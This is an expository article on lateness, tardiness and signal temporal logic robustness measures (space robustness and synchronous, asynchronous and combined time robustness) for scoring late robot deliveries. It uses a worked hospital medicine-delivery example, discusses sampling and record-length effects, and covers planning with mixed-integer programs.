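# Time robustness and lateness measures for scoring missed robot deadlines

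## Deadlines, lateness and signal temporal logic

A lateness measure is a number that records how long before or after its deadline a task finished. Such measures come from scheduling theory, the mathematics of fitting jobs onto a limited number of machines. They are also relevant to robots that fetch and carry, which work to a timetable and sometimes miss it. Robotics researchers often write the timetable in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what a changing quantity must do within given time intervals. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced the language. STL has its own numerical scores, of which space robustness is the more common. It measures how far a signal's values can change before a requirement switches between satisfied and violated. Time robustness measures how far a behaviour can shift in time before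 the same switch. The number of minutes may not be enough to determine how serious a delay is for the person kept waiting.

A planning program needs a numerical measure of lateness when every available plan misses the deadline. Suppose a hospital robot has to bring medicine to a bedside by a certain minute, and the lift breaks down. One plan takes a longer route and arrives a minute late. Another finishes two other errands first and arrives twenty minutes late. A third abandons the delivery. All three fail a yes-or-no test of on-time delivery, so a program that uses only that test can't rank them and may choose the third.

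Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, deal with this situation in self-driving cars. Their planner takes over when the car cannot find a path that obeys every rule, perhaps because another driver is breaking the rules or because the rules are too strict for the road ahead. They observe that true-or-false semantics is poorly suited to planning, since optimisation algorithms often need a quantity to guide them. Such algorithms compare candidate plans and move towards the better ones, which they cannot do when every candidate is equally false.

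Counting misses can also mislead someone judging a system after the fact. *ReDAG-RT* (2026) reports timing tests of ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, under two of its standard ways of running tasks. With four parallel threads, 55.2% of jobs missed their deadlines, and the worst finished about 7 milliseconds late. When tasks ran strictly one after another, 74.8% missed, and the worst finished almost 1.8 seconds late. The serial arrangement's miss rate was about a third higher, but its maximum lateness was nearly 250 times greater.

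### The medicine example

We can compare the measures with a small example in which a hospital robot must be at a patient's bedside with medicine at some minute from 20 to 30. The example runs from minute 0 to minute 60, with one reading of the robot's position per minute. Researchers who schedule real hospital robots use similar but longer windows. *The Multi-Trip Autonomous Mobile Robot Scheduling Problem with Time Windows* (2023) lists 38 drug delivery requests, each with an earliest and a latest time, such as 11:21 and 14:23.

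In four of the five cases, the robot makes a single one-minute visit to the bedside, at minute 25, 30, 31 or 50. In the fifth, it never visits. A visit at minute 25 means that the robot is at the bedside in the reading for minute 25 and elsewhere in all the other readings.

### Lateness, tardiness and the unit penalty

Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, a textbook begun in 1977 and never finished, give the standard definitions. Write C for the time at which a job is complete and d for the time at which it is due. Then

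- lateness: L = C − d
- tardiness: T = max(0, L)
- unit penalty: U = 0 if C ≤ d, and U = 1 if C > d

In the medicine example d is 30 and C is the minute of the visit.

| Case | C | Lateness L | Tardiness T | Unit penalty U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 25 | 25 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit at minute 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit at minute 31 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visit at minute 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
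| No visit | none | no finite value | no finite value | 1 |

The unit penalty expresses the yes-or-no rule as a number, so it gives the last three cases the same score. Tardiness distinguishes one minute late from twenty minutes late. Lateness does too, and it also distinguishes the two punctual visits, because it is negative when the job is early. *Collective Schedules* (2018) describes this as "a bonus for being early", and mostly uses tardiness instead, partly because tardiness is easier to interpret. Whether the score should include the bonus depends on the job. Being five minutes early may help a nurse with a full round but not a patient who is asleep until minute 30.

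A visit that never happens is harder to score because there is no completion time from which to subtract 30. Setting C to infinity ranks "never" below every late arrival, but a single failed delivery then makes the average tardiness of a whole day infinite, however well the other deliveries went. Another option is to use the end of the record: the medicine had not arrived by minute 60, so the lateness must be at least 31. This bound is correct, but it depends on when recording stops. If the record had ended at minute 90, the same failure would have had a lateness of at least 61. Treating 31 as the actual lateness would also make never arriving only eleven minutes worse than arriving at minute 50. Of the three measures, only the unit penalty has an obvious finite value here, and it is the same as for a visit one minute late.

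All three measures also leave out the start of the window. Suppose a robot is required to come between minutes 20 and 30, but it comes at minute 10 and leaves again. Its lateness is −20 and its tardiness and unit penalty are both 0, so none of the measures shows the failure. Scheduling theory does have release dates, which stop a job from starting too soon, but they are constraints on the schedule and are not used to calculate lateness.

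### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Scheduling theorists distinguish between due dates and deadlines, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Lenstra and Shmoys explain that a schedule may be penalized if a job finishes after its *due date*, but is infeasible if a job finishes after its *deadline*. *Expanding Flow Shop Tasks Based on Recursive Functions* (2026) makes the same distinction between desired and ultimate completion times. Real-time computing, the study of computer systems that must produce results on time, uses "deadline" for both and adds an adjective to tell them apart.

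Stavrinides and Karatza (2025), in *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. After a *soft* deadline, the result still has some value, which shrinks as time passes. For example, a program that responds to a keystroke late is more annoying the longer it takes. After a *firm* deadline, the result is useless but the miss is not catastrophic, as when a video player discards a frame that arrives after the next one is already on screen. After a *hard* deadline, the result is useless and the miss is catastrophic. Their example is a patient-monitoring system, where patients may die if an analysis is delayed.

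*Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024) notes that some authors class firm deadlines as soft because little depends on them, while others describe them as non-critical hard deadlines.

On these definitions, the yes-or-no rule fits firm deadlines best, because a late result is worth the same as a missing one. It fits hard deadlines less well because it ignores how late the result is, and Stavrinides and Karatza hold that the damage from missing a hard deadline increases with time.

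Much research has treated deadlines as all-or-nothing, which Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, attribute to a division of labour. If every deadline is absolute, an engineer can check that a system is correct from a few figures, such as the longest time each task can take, without knowing what the system is for. In a hard real-time system, tardiness must be zero. Once misses are allowed, the consequences depend on the application. A film player at 40 frames per second has 25 milliseconds to decode each frame, and if it overruns, the viewer sees blocks of stray pixels. When a controller in a car or an aircraft overruns, the machinery may carry on with the previous command. One overrun may do little harm, but the vehicle can become uncontrollable if overruns happen too often or too many times in a row. For soft tasks, they add, "sometimes a late result is better than no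 result".

In some settings, the all-or-nothing rule also matches what the parties agreed. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) models systems in which any task that misses its deadline fails irrecoverably. One of its examples is a warehouse order that has missed its shipping date. The warehouse may still be able to deliver the goods, but a late delivery would not meet its contractual requirement.

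The medicine could fall under any of the three headings. A daily vitamin tablet is still worth having at minute 50. A sedative meant to calm the patient before a scan at minute 35 is useless by then, though the hospital can rebook the scan. If the medicine treats a severe allergic reaction, the patient may die without it. The table of lateness would be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other information, such as a function that assigns a value to each completion time.

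### Signal temporal logic

Lateness only applies to a job that is completed at a single moment. Many requirements on robots have no such moment, for example keeping half a metre away from people at all times, or staying within range of the wireless network until the battery is full. STL can express both these requirements and deadlines. This account follows Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*.

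A *signal* is the record of the robot's state over time, and x(t) is the state at time t. A *predicate* is a basic condition that is true or false at each moment. Each predicate has a function μ that maps the state to a number, and the predicate is true when that number is zero or more. For example, if μ is 1 minus the robot's distance from the bed in metres, the predicate "bedside" is true when the robot is within one metre of the bed.

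Larger formulas combine predicates using "not", "and", "or" and time operators. The basic time operator is "until", which has an interval attached. The formula "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true at some moment within the interval and φ holds up to that moment. The two operators that matter most for deadlines are special cases of "until".

- F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b.
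- G[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.

The robot's task is F[20,30] bedside, evaluated at minute 0. Intervals are relative to the time of evaluation, so the same formula evaluated at minute 1 covers minutes 21 to 31. F stands for "future" and G for "globally", though some authors use a diamond and a square instead.

The true-or-false meaning of a formula can itself take the form of a number. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, use a *characteristic function*, written χ, which equals +1 where a formula is true and −1 where it is false. Its rules are short:

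- for a predicate, χ is +1 if μ(x(t)) ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise
- for "not φ", reverse the sign of χ for φ
- for "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two values; for "φ or ψ", the larger
- for F[a,b] φ, take the largest value of χ for φ between t + a and t + b
- for G[a,b] φ, take the smallest value over the same stretch

When the robot visits at minute 25, χ for "bedside" is −1 at minutes 20 to 24, +1 at minute 25, and −1 again from minute 26. The largest value between minutes 20 and 30 is +1, so the formula is true. The visit at minute 30 also gives +1. If the robot visits at minute 31, at minute 50 or not at all, all eleven values in the window are −1, so the maximum is −1. So far, STL scores these three cases the same, as the unit penalty does, but unlike the unit penalty it would also reject the visit at minute 10.

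### Space robustness

Rodionova and colleagues describe space robustness as measuring how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula, whereas the characteristic function χ records only whether it does. Space robustness follows the rules just given, except that the score of a predicate is μ(x(t)) itself rather than only its sign, +1 or −1. "Not" still reverses the sign, "and" and G take a minimum, and "or" and F take a maximum. A formula beginning with G therefore gets the score of its worst moment, and one beginning with F gets the score of its best. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this max-and-min version as the most common in testing and monitoring.

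A positive score means that the formula is true, a negative score means that it is false, and the size of the score gives the margin. A score of zero is inconclusive. A robot exactly one metre from the bed scores 0 for "bedside", which is true, and also 0 for "not bedside", which is false, because negating a formula only reverses the sign of its score.

In this example, the robot waits at a docking station 40 metres from the bed and travels at 20 metres a minute. It leaves the dock two minutes before its visit and goes back at the same speed afterwards. The value of μ is −39 at the dock, −19 halfway and +1 at the bed. The score of F[20,30] bedside is the largest of these values between minutes 20 and 30.

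| Case | Closest distance to the bed, minutes 20–30 | χ | Space robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 25 | 0 m | +1 | +1 |
| Visit at minute 30 | 0 m | +1 | +1 |
| Visit at minute 31 | 20 m | −1 | −19 |
| Visit at minute 50 | 40 m | −1 | −39 |
| No visit | 40 m | −1 | −39 |

When several requirements must all hold, their combined score is the lowest of their individual scores. Suppose the robot must also keep at least half a metre from people throughout the hour, which is a G formula, and that its closest approach is 0.7 metres, when it passes a visitor on its trip at minute 25. The G formula scores 0.2, the margin at the worst moment of the hour. The delivery scores 1, so the two requirements together score 0.2.

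The scores of −19 and −39 for the late cases are distances in metres, not delays. Nothing the robot does after the window closes at minute 30 affects them. The visit at minute 31 scores −19 because the robot was halfway down the corridor at minute 30. Had it come at minute 32, it would still have been at the dock when the window closed, and it would have scored −39, the same as for a visit at minute 50 or no visit at all. The scores can even rank a missed delivery above a late one. A robot that stands three metres from the bed for the whole window and never goes in scores −2, far better than the robot that delivers the medicine one minute late.

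The punctual cases tie as well. The robot that comes at minute 25 could lose five minutes to a blocked corridor and still be on time, while the one that comes at minute 30 has no time to spare, yet both score +1. In *Trajectory Optimization for UAV-Based Medical Delivery with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Chen, Suo and colleagues (2025) plan drone flights that bring blood to several hospitals, each with its own time window. They score each delivery by the same formula, taking the largest value within the window of a tolerance minus the distance to the hospital. They include the score in their objective partly to encourage early delivery, but the formula does not reward it, since a drone that arrives in the last second of the window scores as well as one that arrives in the first.

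Halder and colleagues found a similar tie in a driving example. Two paths swing equally far out of the lane to pass a broken-down vehicle, but only one returns. Both have the same space robustness for the lane rule, because the minimum depends only on the widest point of the swing. They conclude that neither space robustness nor time robustness alone is suitable for choosing the least bad plan, and their score combines the two.

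In a hospital these ties could affect who gets attention first. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robot that checks a patient's care against STL formulas and ranks its alerts by robustness, which the paper treats as the severity of the violation. The design is conceptual, and its one-day trace is only an illustration. In that trace, a blood pressure of 152 scores −12 against an upper limit of 140, and a measurement cut short by a faulty device scores −21. Ranking by size alone puts the device fault ahead of the high blood pressure, although the two scores have no common unit. The example also requires blood pressure to respond within one to three hours of each pill. If this requirement is scored by space robustness on the pressure reading, a patient whose pressure has not moved by the third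 hour gets the same score whether it falls ten minutes later or not at all.

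## Time robustness: how far a behaviour can shift in time

Time robustness scores a late delivery in minutes, whereas space robustness scores it in metres. Donzé and Maler proposed the measure in 2010. The score is roughly how far the robot's whole record can shift in time before a met requirement is violated or a violated one is met, with a minus sign if the requirement was violated to begin with. If the deadline is minute 30 and the robot arrives at minute 50, the record must shift 20 minutes earlier to meet the deadline, so the score is about −20. If the robot arrives at minute 25, the record can shift five minutes later before the delivery is late, so the score is about 5.

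Tumova and colleagues describe the measure as robustness "against delays and advancements". Most researchers use it to find out how much disturbance a working plan can absorb. Grading deliveries that have already failed is a secondary use.

*Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest analysis and distinguishes two versions of the score. The asynchronous version, θ, allows each predicate in a formula to shift by a different amount, while the synchronous version, η, shifts all the predicates together. Each version has a forward form (θ⁺ and η⁺) and a backward form (θ⁻ and η⁻), measured from the moment of evaluation.

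### Asynchronous time robustness

For a single predicate p, θ⁺ is the length of time for which p keeps its present truth value, looking forward. The sign shows what that value is. In terms of the characteristic function χ, which is +1 for true and −1 for false:

- θ⁺ of p at time t = χ(t) × the largest τ ≥ 0 such that χ stays the same from t to t + τ
- θ⁻ of p at time t = χ(t) × the largest τ ≥ 0 such that χ stays the same from t − τ to t

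Suppose the robot visits the bedside at minute 50. It is elsewhere from minute 30 through minute 49, so θ⁺ of "bedside" at minute 30 is −19. The predicate is true at minute 50 but false again at minute 51, so θ⁺ at minute 50 is 0.

Larger formulas are scored by the same rules as in χ and space robustness. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" and G take the smallest score, and "or" and F take the largest. For "φ until ψ" with interval [a,b], each moment t′ from t + a to t + b has a value, which is the smaller of the score of ψ at t′ and the lowest score of φ from t up to but not including t′. The formula's score at time t is the largest of these values.

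The rule for F gives the delivery formula F[20,30] bedside the largest of the eleven scores of "bedside" from minute 20 to minute 30. The table shows three of those scores and the result.

| Case | θ⁺ of "bedside" at minute 20 | At minute 25 | At minute 30 | θ⁺ of F[20,30] bedside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 25 | −4 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Visit at minute 30 | −9 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit at minute 31 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
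| Visit at minute 50 | −29 | −24 | −19 | −19 |
| No visit | −40 | −35 | −30 | −30 |

At minute 30, the second row is zero because the robot is at the bedside and about to leave, while the third is zero because the robot is still away and about to arrive.

Accounts of the 2010 definition differ. Rodionova and colleagues regard it as close to θ, apart from technical details such as their use of a supremum (least upper bound), since a maximum may not exist in continuous time. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one uniform shift of the entire record, which is closer to η. The first reading seems right, because the 2010 definition, as reproduced in Rodionova and colleagues' 2021 paper, scores each predicate separately and then applies the rules above.

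### Synchronous time robustness

The definitions of η⁺ and η⁻ have the same form but apply to the whole formula at once. η⁺ of φ at time t is χ of φ multiplied by how long φ keeps its truth value after t. η⁻ instead uses how long φ has kept that value before t. There are no rules for building η from the scores of a formula's parts, so one first has to work out when the whole formula is true.

If the robot comes at minute 25, F[20,30] bedside is true at minute 0. Evaluated at minute 5, the formula covers minutes 25 to 35, which just includes the visit. Evaluated at minute 6, it covers minutes 26 to 36 and is false, so η⁺ at minute 0 is 5. In the other direction, the formula is still true at minute −5, when it covers minutes 15 to 25, and false at minute −6, so η⁻ is also 5.

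Evaluating later has the same effect as shifting the robot's whole behaviour earlier. So η⁺ measures how far the behaviour can shift earlier without changing the verdict, and η⁻ measures how far it can shift later.

Papers use the names "left" and "right" inconsistently. In 2021, Rodionova and colleagues called θ⁺ the *right* time robustness, presumably because it is measured to the right along the time axis. In 2022 they called the same quantity *left*, because it limits how far the behaviour can shift to the left, that is, earlier, though the definitions had hardly changed. Halder and colleagues still list left-time and right-time robustness as separate measures in 2026, so anyone comparing papers has to check the formula behind each name.

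### Scores for the medicine delivery

Below are the four scores for the five cases, all evaluated at minute 0. The record runs from minute 0 to minute 60, and each count stops when the next step would need a reading from outside that range.

| Case | θ⁺ | θ⁻ | η⁺ | η⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 25 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Visit at minute 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Visit at minute 31 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
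| Visit at minute 50 | −19 | −20 | −19 | −20 |
| No visit | −30 | −20 | −30 | −20 |

For the punctual visits, η⁻ is the spare time before the deadline, which is five minutes for the visit at minute 25 and zero for the visit at minute 30. Space robustness gave both visits the same score. η⁺ is how much earlier each visit could happen and still fall within the window, which is five minutes for the first and ten for the second. The second visit's higher η⁺ does not mean that the measure favours later visits.

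After a miss, the forward-looking scores, θ⁺ and η⁺, are the ones that show the delay, because the robot would have had to come earlier. They distinguish a visit at minute 31 from one at minute 50, and both from no visit. Neither the unit penalty nor space robustness does this. A hospital that wanted one figure per delivery could report η⁻ when the robot is on time and η⁺ when it is late. The five cases would then score 5, 0, 0, −19 and −30.

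A robot that comes too early needs to shift its visit later. If it visits at minute 10 and leaves, θ⁻ and η⁻ are both −9, while θ⁺ and η⁺ are both −30, the same as for no visit. This robot was punctual when measured by tardiness, but its time robustness scores are all negative because it failed the task. Only the backward-looking scores show that it was a near miss.

### What the scores guarantee

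Rodionova and colleagues proved in 2021 that θ is *sound*, and in 2022 they stated the same result for η. Soundness means that, as with space robustness, the formula is true if the score is positive and false if it is negative. If the score is zero, the formula may be either true or false.

With one reading per minute, if η⁺ has absolute value r, the robot's whole behaviour can move up to r minutes earlier without changing the verdict, but moving it r + 1 minutes earlier changes the verdict. Rodionova and colleagues also show that η changes by one unit per unit of time. The absolute value of η⁺ falls by 1 each minute until it reaches 0. For the visit at minute 50, η⁺ is −19 at minute 0, −18 at minute 1 and 0 at minute 19. At minute 20 the window covers minutes 40 to 50, so the formula becomes true and η⁺ jumps to 10.

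Delaying the visit is equivalent to moving the evaluation earlier, so each extra minute of delay lowers the score by exactly one point. A visit at minute 51 scores −20, and one at minute 52 scores −21. Every minute of waiting counts equally, as it does with ordinary lateness.

The guarantee for θ is weaker. Any shifts of up to |θ| leave the verdict unchanged, but larger shifts may also leave it unchanged. When the evaluation moves by τ minutes in the direction of the score, |θ| is at least r − τ.

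The absolute value of θ is never greater than that of η. The two are equal in two cases, provided that any "not" applies directly to a predicate. In the first, the formula is false and its only other operators are "or" and F, which is why θ and η agree for every missed delivery in the table. In the second, the formula is true and its only other operators are "and" and G.

For the punctual visits, θ⁺ is 0 while η⁺ is 5 or 10. The difference comes from the rule for F, not from shifting predicates separately, because this formula has only one predicate. The rule takes the best single minute in the window and measures how long the robot stays at the bedside from then on, which is 0 for a one-minute visit. It doesn't account for the fact that a visit shifted out of minute 25 would land in another minute of the window.

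A longer visit narrows the gap. If the robot stays at the bedside from minute 25 to minute 35, θ⁺ rises to 10 and η⁺ to 15, while θ⁻ and η⁻ are both 5. So θ⁻ measures the spare time before the deadline when the robot waits with the medicine until the deadline or later, but shows no spare time when the robot drops the medicine off and leaves, however early in the window it came.

### When a robot and a nurse keep separate time

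Asynchronous shifts matter when two parties can be early or late independently. Suppose the delivery counts only if a nurse is there to receive it, so the formula is F[20,30] (robot and nurse). The robot is at the bedside from minute 24 to 26 and the nurse from minute 22 to 28.

η⁺ is 6. If both come six minutes early, the robot is there from minute 18 to minute 20, the nurse is there too, and minute 20 lies inside the window. But a nurse who comes five minutes early, while the robot keeps to its timetable, leaves at minute 23 and misses the robot. The synchronous score says nothing about this case, because it assumes that the two move together.

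θ⁺ is 2. At minute 24 the robot will stay for two more minutes and the nurse for four, "and" takes the smaller number, and no other minute in the window does better. The robot and the nurse can therefore each be up to two minutes early, by different amounts, without spoiling the delivery. The true limit in this example is four minutes, so θ⁺ is cautious, but η⁺ would be dangerous as a guide to what the nurse can do alone. Its advantage is that planners can optimise it with less computation.

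Both forward-looking scores cover only shifts in one direction. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an abstract example that fits the ward. A patient needs robot A or robot B at the bedside at minute 25. Robot A is there from minute 23 to minute 25, and robot B from minute 24 to minute 27. θ⁺ is 2 because robot B stays until two minutes after minute 25, and θ⁻ is 2 because robot A arrives two minutes before it. If both robots are up to two minutes early, or both are up to two minutes late, at least one is still there at minute 25. If robot A is one minute early and robot B is two minutes late, neither is there at minute 25.

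Their combined score fixes this by measuring how long a predicate keeps its truth value in both directions at once. Robot A scores 0 and robot B scores 1, so the formula scores 1. The absolute value of the combined score is never greater than that of θ⁺ or θ⁻, and any mixture of early and late shifts no larger than the combined score's absolute value is guaranteed to leave the verdict unchanged.

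All these results concern predicates that move along the time axis unchanged. This is reasonable for "the nurse is at the bedside", which depends only on the nurse. But "the robot is at least half a metre from the nurse" depends on both of them, and if only the nurse comes three minutes early, the distance between them changes in a new way rather than repeating the same pattern three minutes earlier. Rodionova and colleagues point out that shifting parts of the state separately may not correspond to any shift of the predicates. In their example of three drones, the correspondence holds because each predicate refers to a single drone.

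### Ties at zero

In the medicine example, θ⁺ is 0 for visits at minutes 25, 30 and 31, although the first two met the deadline and the third missed it. η⁺ handles the first two better, but the suggested combination of η⁻ for on-time visits and η⁺ for late ones still gives 0 for both minute 30 and minute 31.

With space robustness, a robot scores zero only if it stops exactly one metre from the bed, but zero is a common score when time is measured in whole minutes. Any delivery that misses by a single reading scores zero, and those are the cases in which someone is most likely to ask whether the deadline was met. Reporting χ next to the score is an easy fix, but a planner that maximises the score alone would still treat the two deliveries as equally good. Some measures of how far a deadline must be relaxed give near misses and successes different scores.

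### Sampling

The visit at minute 50 is 20 minutes late but scores −19, because the definition measures how long the robot's absence continues, up to the last reading before it arrives. In continuous time, θ⁺ is −20 if the robot is at the bedside from minute 50 to minute 51, and −1 if it arrives at minute 31.

A one-minute error hardly matters when the robot arrives at minute 50, but the error grows with the gap between readings. Suppose the hospital logs the robot's position every five minutes, and the robot is away at minutes 30, 35, 40 and 45 and at the bedside at minute 50. It stays away for three intervals after the deadline, so it scores −15 minutes for the same 20-minute delay. A robot first recorded at the bedside at minute 35 scores 0. Scores from logs with different sampling rates are therefore comparable only after the missing interval is added back.

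### The end of the record

The score of −30 for no visit depends on the length of the record. The robot was still away when recording stopped, 30 minutes after the deadline. If recording had continued to minute 90, the same failure would have scored −60. A robot that arrived at minute 61 would score −30 on the longer record, the same score as no visit on the shorter one. Lateness had a similar problem, because its lower bound for an unfinished job also grew with the record.

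The 2022 analysis assumes that time extends without limit in both directions, which makes the score for "never" minus infinity. The 2021 paper uses a finite horizon long enough to decide whether the formula is true. For F[20,30] bedside, 30 minutes is enough. But if the record stops at minute 30, the count from minute 30 cannot go any further, so θ⁺ is 0 whether the visit happens at minute 31, at minute 50 or never. A record long enough to show that a deadline was missed may therefore be too short to show by how much. To grade delays of up to half an hour, the planner or monitor needs a horizon that extends half an hour past the deadline.

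### Looking backward from a late delivery

θ⁻ is −20 for every late arrival and for no arrival. This is unavoidable, because θ⁻ looks backward from moments inside the window, and up to minute 30 all these records are identical. The number 20 is the distance from the start of the record to the start of the window. It would be 50 if recording had begun half an hour earlier.

The combined score from 2023 has the same problem in a less obvious form. If the count stops at both ends of the record, the visit at minute 50 scores −19, and a visit at any minute from 51 to 60 scores −20, the same as no visit, because the backward count sets a floor of −20. The combined score does treat the visit at minute 10 as a near miss, giving it −9. It works well for small errors on either side of the window but poorly for large ones.

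### Delays together with errors in position

A robot may run late and also stop in slightly the wrong place. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) shows that a plan's space robustness and time robustness, measured separately, overstate the position error and delay it can tolerate at the same time.

Suppose the robot waits 0.9 metres from the bed from minute 22 to minute 28, moves right up to it at minute 29, and is back in the corridor at minute 30. The predicate allows a distance of one metre. With no delay, the plan tolerates a position error of a full metre, because the robot is right at the bed at minute 29. With no position error, it tolerates a delay of eight minutes, because the reading from minute 22 would then fall on minute 30, still inside the window. The plan does not tolerate both at once, because after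 an eight-minute delay only that 0.9-metre reading is left inside the window, and a position error of more than ten centimetres would make the delivery fail.

Schön and Lindemann therefore replace the single score with a set of pairs, each made up of a distance and a time, in which neither value can improve without the other getting worse. Here the pairs are one metre with one minute, and 0.1 metres with eight minutes. They reject treating time as another spatial dimension, because the change in position that a delay causes depends on the robot's speed at the time.

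They define temporal robustness as the largest shift, early or late, that keeps a satisfied requirement satisfied. If the signal is the robot's distance from the bed, the visit at minute 25 scores 5 and the visit at minute 30 scores 0. A late delivery has no score because it violates the requirement before any shift. The definition is useful for testing a plan that meets the requirement, but it doesn't cover the missed deadlines that a lateness measure has to score.

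### Scores from event logs

Many hospital systems record events and their times, such as "loaded, 11:02" and "delivered, 11:25", rather than a robot's position every minute. Silvetti and colleagues define time robustness for such logs using metric interval temporal logic, which is related to STL and has the same timed operators. One of their example requirements is that someone must measure a patient's blood pressure between 10 and 20 minutes after an injection.

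Their score depends on the distance from an event to the edges of its window. For a delivery at minute v and a window from a to b, both counted from minute 0, it is the smaller of v − a and b − v. If a is 0, only b − v counts, because the event cannot come too early. For the medicine, with a log that starts at minute 0:

| Case | Score from the event log |
|---|---|
| Visit at minute 10 | −10 |
| Visit at minute 25 | 5 |
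| Visit at minute 30 | 0 |
| Visit at minute 31 | −1 |
| Visit at minute 50 | −20 |
| No visit | −∞ |

For late visits, this score is lateness with the sign reversed, and it also depends on the start of the window. The one-minute miss no longer ties with the last-minute success, the count is not off by one, and the end of the record does not affect the score. Zero is still inconclusive for formulas in general, but for a plain F formula like this one it means that the event fell exactly on the edge of the window, which counts as success. A delivery that never happens still gets an infinite score, which affects averages in the same way as an infinite completion time.

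Silvetti and colleagues tested whether the score reflects real tolerance to timing errors. They took three drone logs with scores of 5, 3 and 1 and made a thousand altered copies of each, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2 time units to every timestamp. The requirement still held in 86%, 79% and 44% of the copies, respectively. They then tested 20,000 altered copies of the log that scored 3. The requirement always held when the errors added up to less than 3, as their theorem predicts, and often held when the errors were larger. Like θ, the score is a conservative estimate, because events that are all late together can keep the right distance from one another.

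Silvetti and colleagues also applied the score to simulated robots that carry medical items from the pharmacy of Ghent University Hospital. They set the delivery window for each loaded item to the average delivery time in a run without faults, plus or minus two standard deviations. They simulated a month in which robots could break down and drop what they were carrying. With ten robots, the median score was −650 seconds, and the middle half of the scores ran from −5,661 to 9. With forty robots, the median was −3 and the middle half ran from −512 to 15.

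The lopsided ranges come partly from the measure itself. A delivered item scores at most half the width of its window, when it arrives in the middle, while a dropped item loses a point for every second it waits. The requirement also begins with G, so the worst delay in an item's log sets the score for the whole log, however many other trips were on time.

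## Planning robot motion with time to spare

A planner can leave room for timing errors by searching for the motion with the highest time robustness, a problem Rodionova and colleagues set out in 2021. The planner chooses a control input, such as an acceleration, for each time step, and a model of the robot turns these inputs into a path. The planner looks for the inputs whose path satisfies the formula with the largest θ⁺ or θ⁻. It rejects any path that scores below a chosen positive minimum, so the method only works if at least one plan meets the deadline with time to spare. If every plan is late, the planner has to relax the deadline.

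### Why gradient methods fail

Many planning programs improve a path by following a gradient, which means repeatedly making the small change that would raise the score fastest. Space robustness often responds to small changes. If the robot is waiting three metres from the bed, moving it ten centimetres closer raises the score from −2 to −1.9.

The same ten centimetres do not change time robustness, because "bedside" is still false at every minute. θ⁺ can change only when the robot crosses the one-metre line, and it may then jump by many minutes. The gradient is therefore usually zero, which gives a gradient method no direction for improving the plan.

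Planners that maximise space robustness often smooth the maxima and minima in its definition. Rodionova and colleagues point out that this does not work for time robustness, which also involves shifts in time, so they used a mixed-integer linear program.

### Counting backward with zeros and ones

A linear program finds the best values for a set of variables when the objective and constraints are linear. A mixed-integer linear program also restricts some variables to whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can record a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the robot is at the bedside at minute 25.

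Let z be that variable. In the medicine example, μ for "bedside" lies between −39 and 1. If the robot travels along a straight corridor that ends at the bed, μ is a linear function of its position, as the method requires. Two constraints then tie z to μ, where ε is a very small positive number:

- μ ≤ (1 + ε)z − ε
- μ ≥ −39(1 − z)

If z is 1, μ must be between 0 and 1, so the robot is within a metre of the bed. If z is 0, μ must be negative, so the robot is further away.

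The program now converts the 0s and 1s, one for each time step, into durations. It uses two counters that start at 0 and run backward from the end of the record. The counter c¹ adds 1 for each successive 1 and resets to 0 at any 0. The counter c⁰ subtracts 1 for each successive 0 and resets to 0 at any 1.

- c¹(t) = (c¹(t + 1) + 1) × z(t)
- c⁰(t) = (c⁰(t + 1) − 1) × (1 − z(t))
- θ⁺(t) = c¹(t) + c⁰(t) − χ(t)

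Subtracting χ removes the current reading from the count, because θ⁺ counts only the readings after time t. Rodionova and colleagues work through a sequence of eight readings:

| Step t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c¹ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c⁰ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| χ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
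| θ⁺ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

At step 3 there are three 1s in a row, so c¹ is 3 and θ⁺ is 2, which means the predicate will stay true for two more steps. At step 6 there are two 0s in a row, so c⁰ is −2 and θ⁺ is −1.

The counter formulas multiply variables together, which a linear program does not allow. But when one factor can only be 0 or 1 and the other has known limits, a few linear inequalities can replace the multiplication. Additional 0/1 variables select the largest or smallest score for "or", "and", F and G.

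Tumova and colleagues note that mixed-integer programs are NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. In practice, solvers use branch and bound. They fix some variables at 0 or 1, calculate the best score still possible, and abandon the branch if an earlier plan does better. This finds the best plan in reasonable time if the robot's dynamics and the predicates are linear or convex. The number of 0/1 variables grows with the complexity of the formula, the length of the path and the fineness of the time steps.

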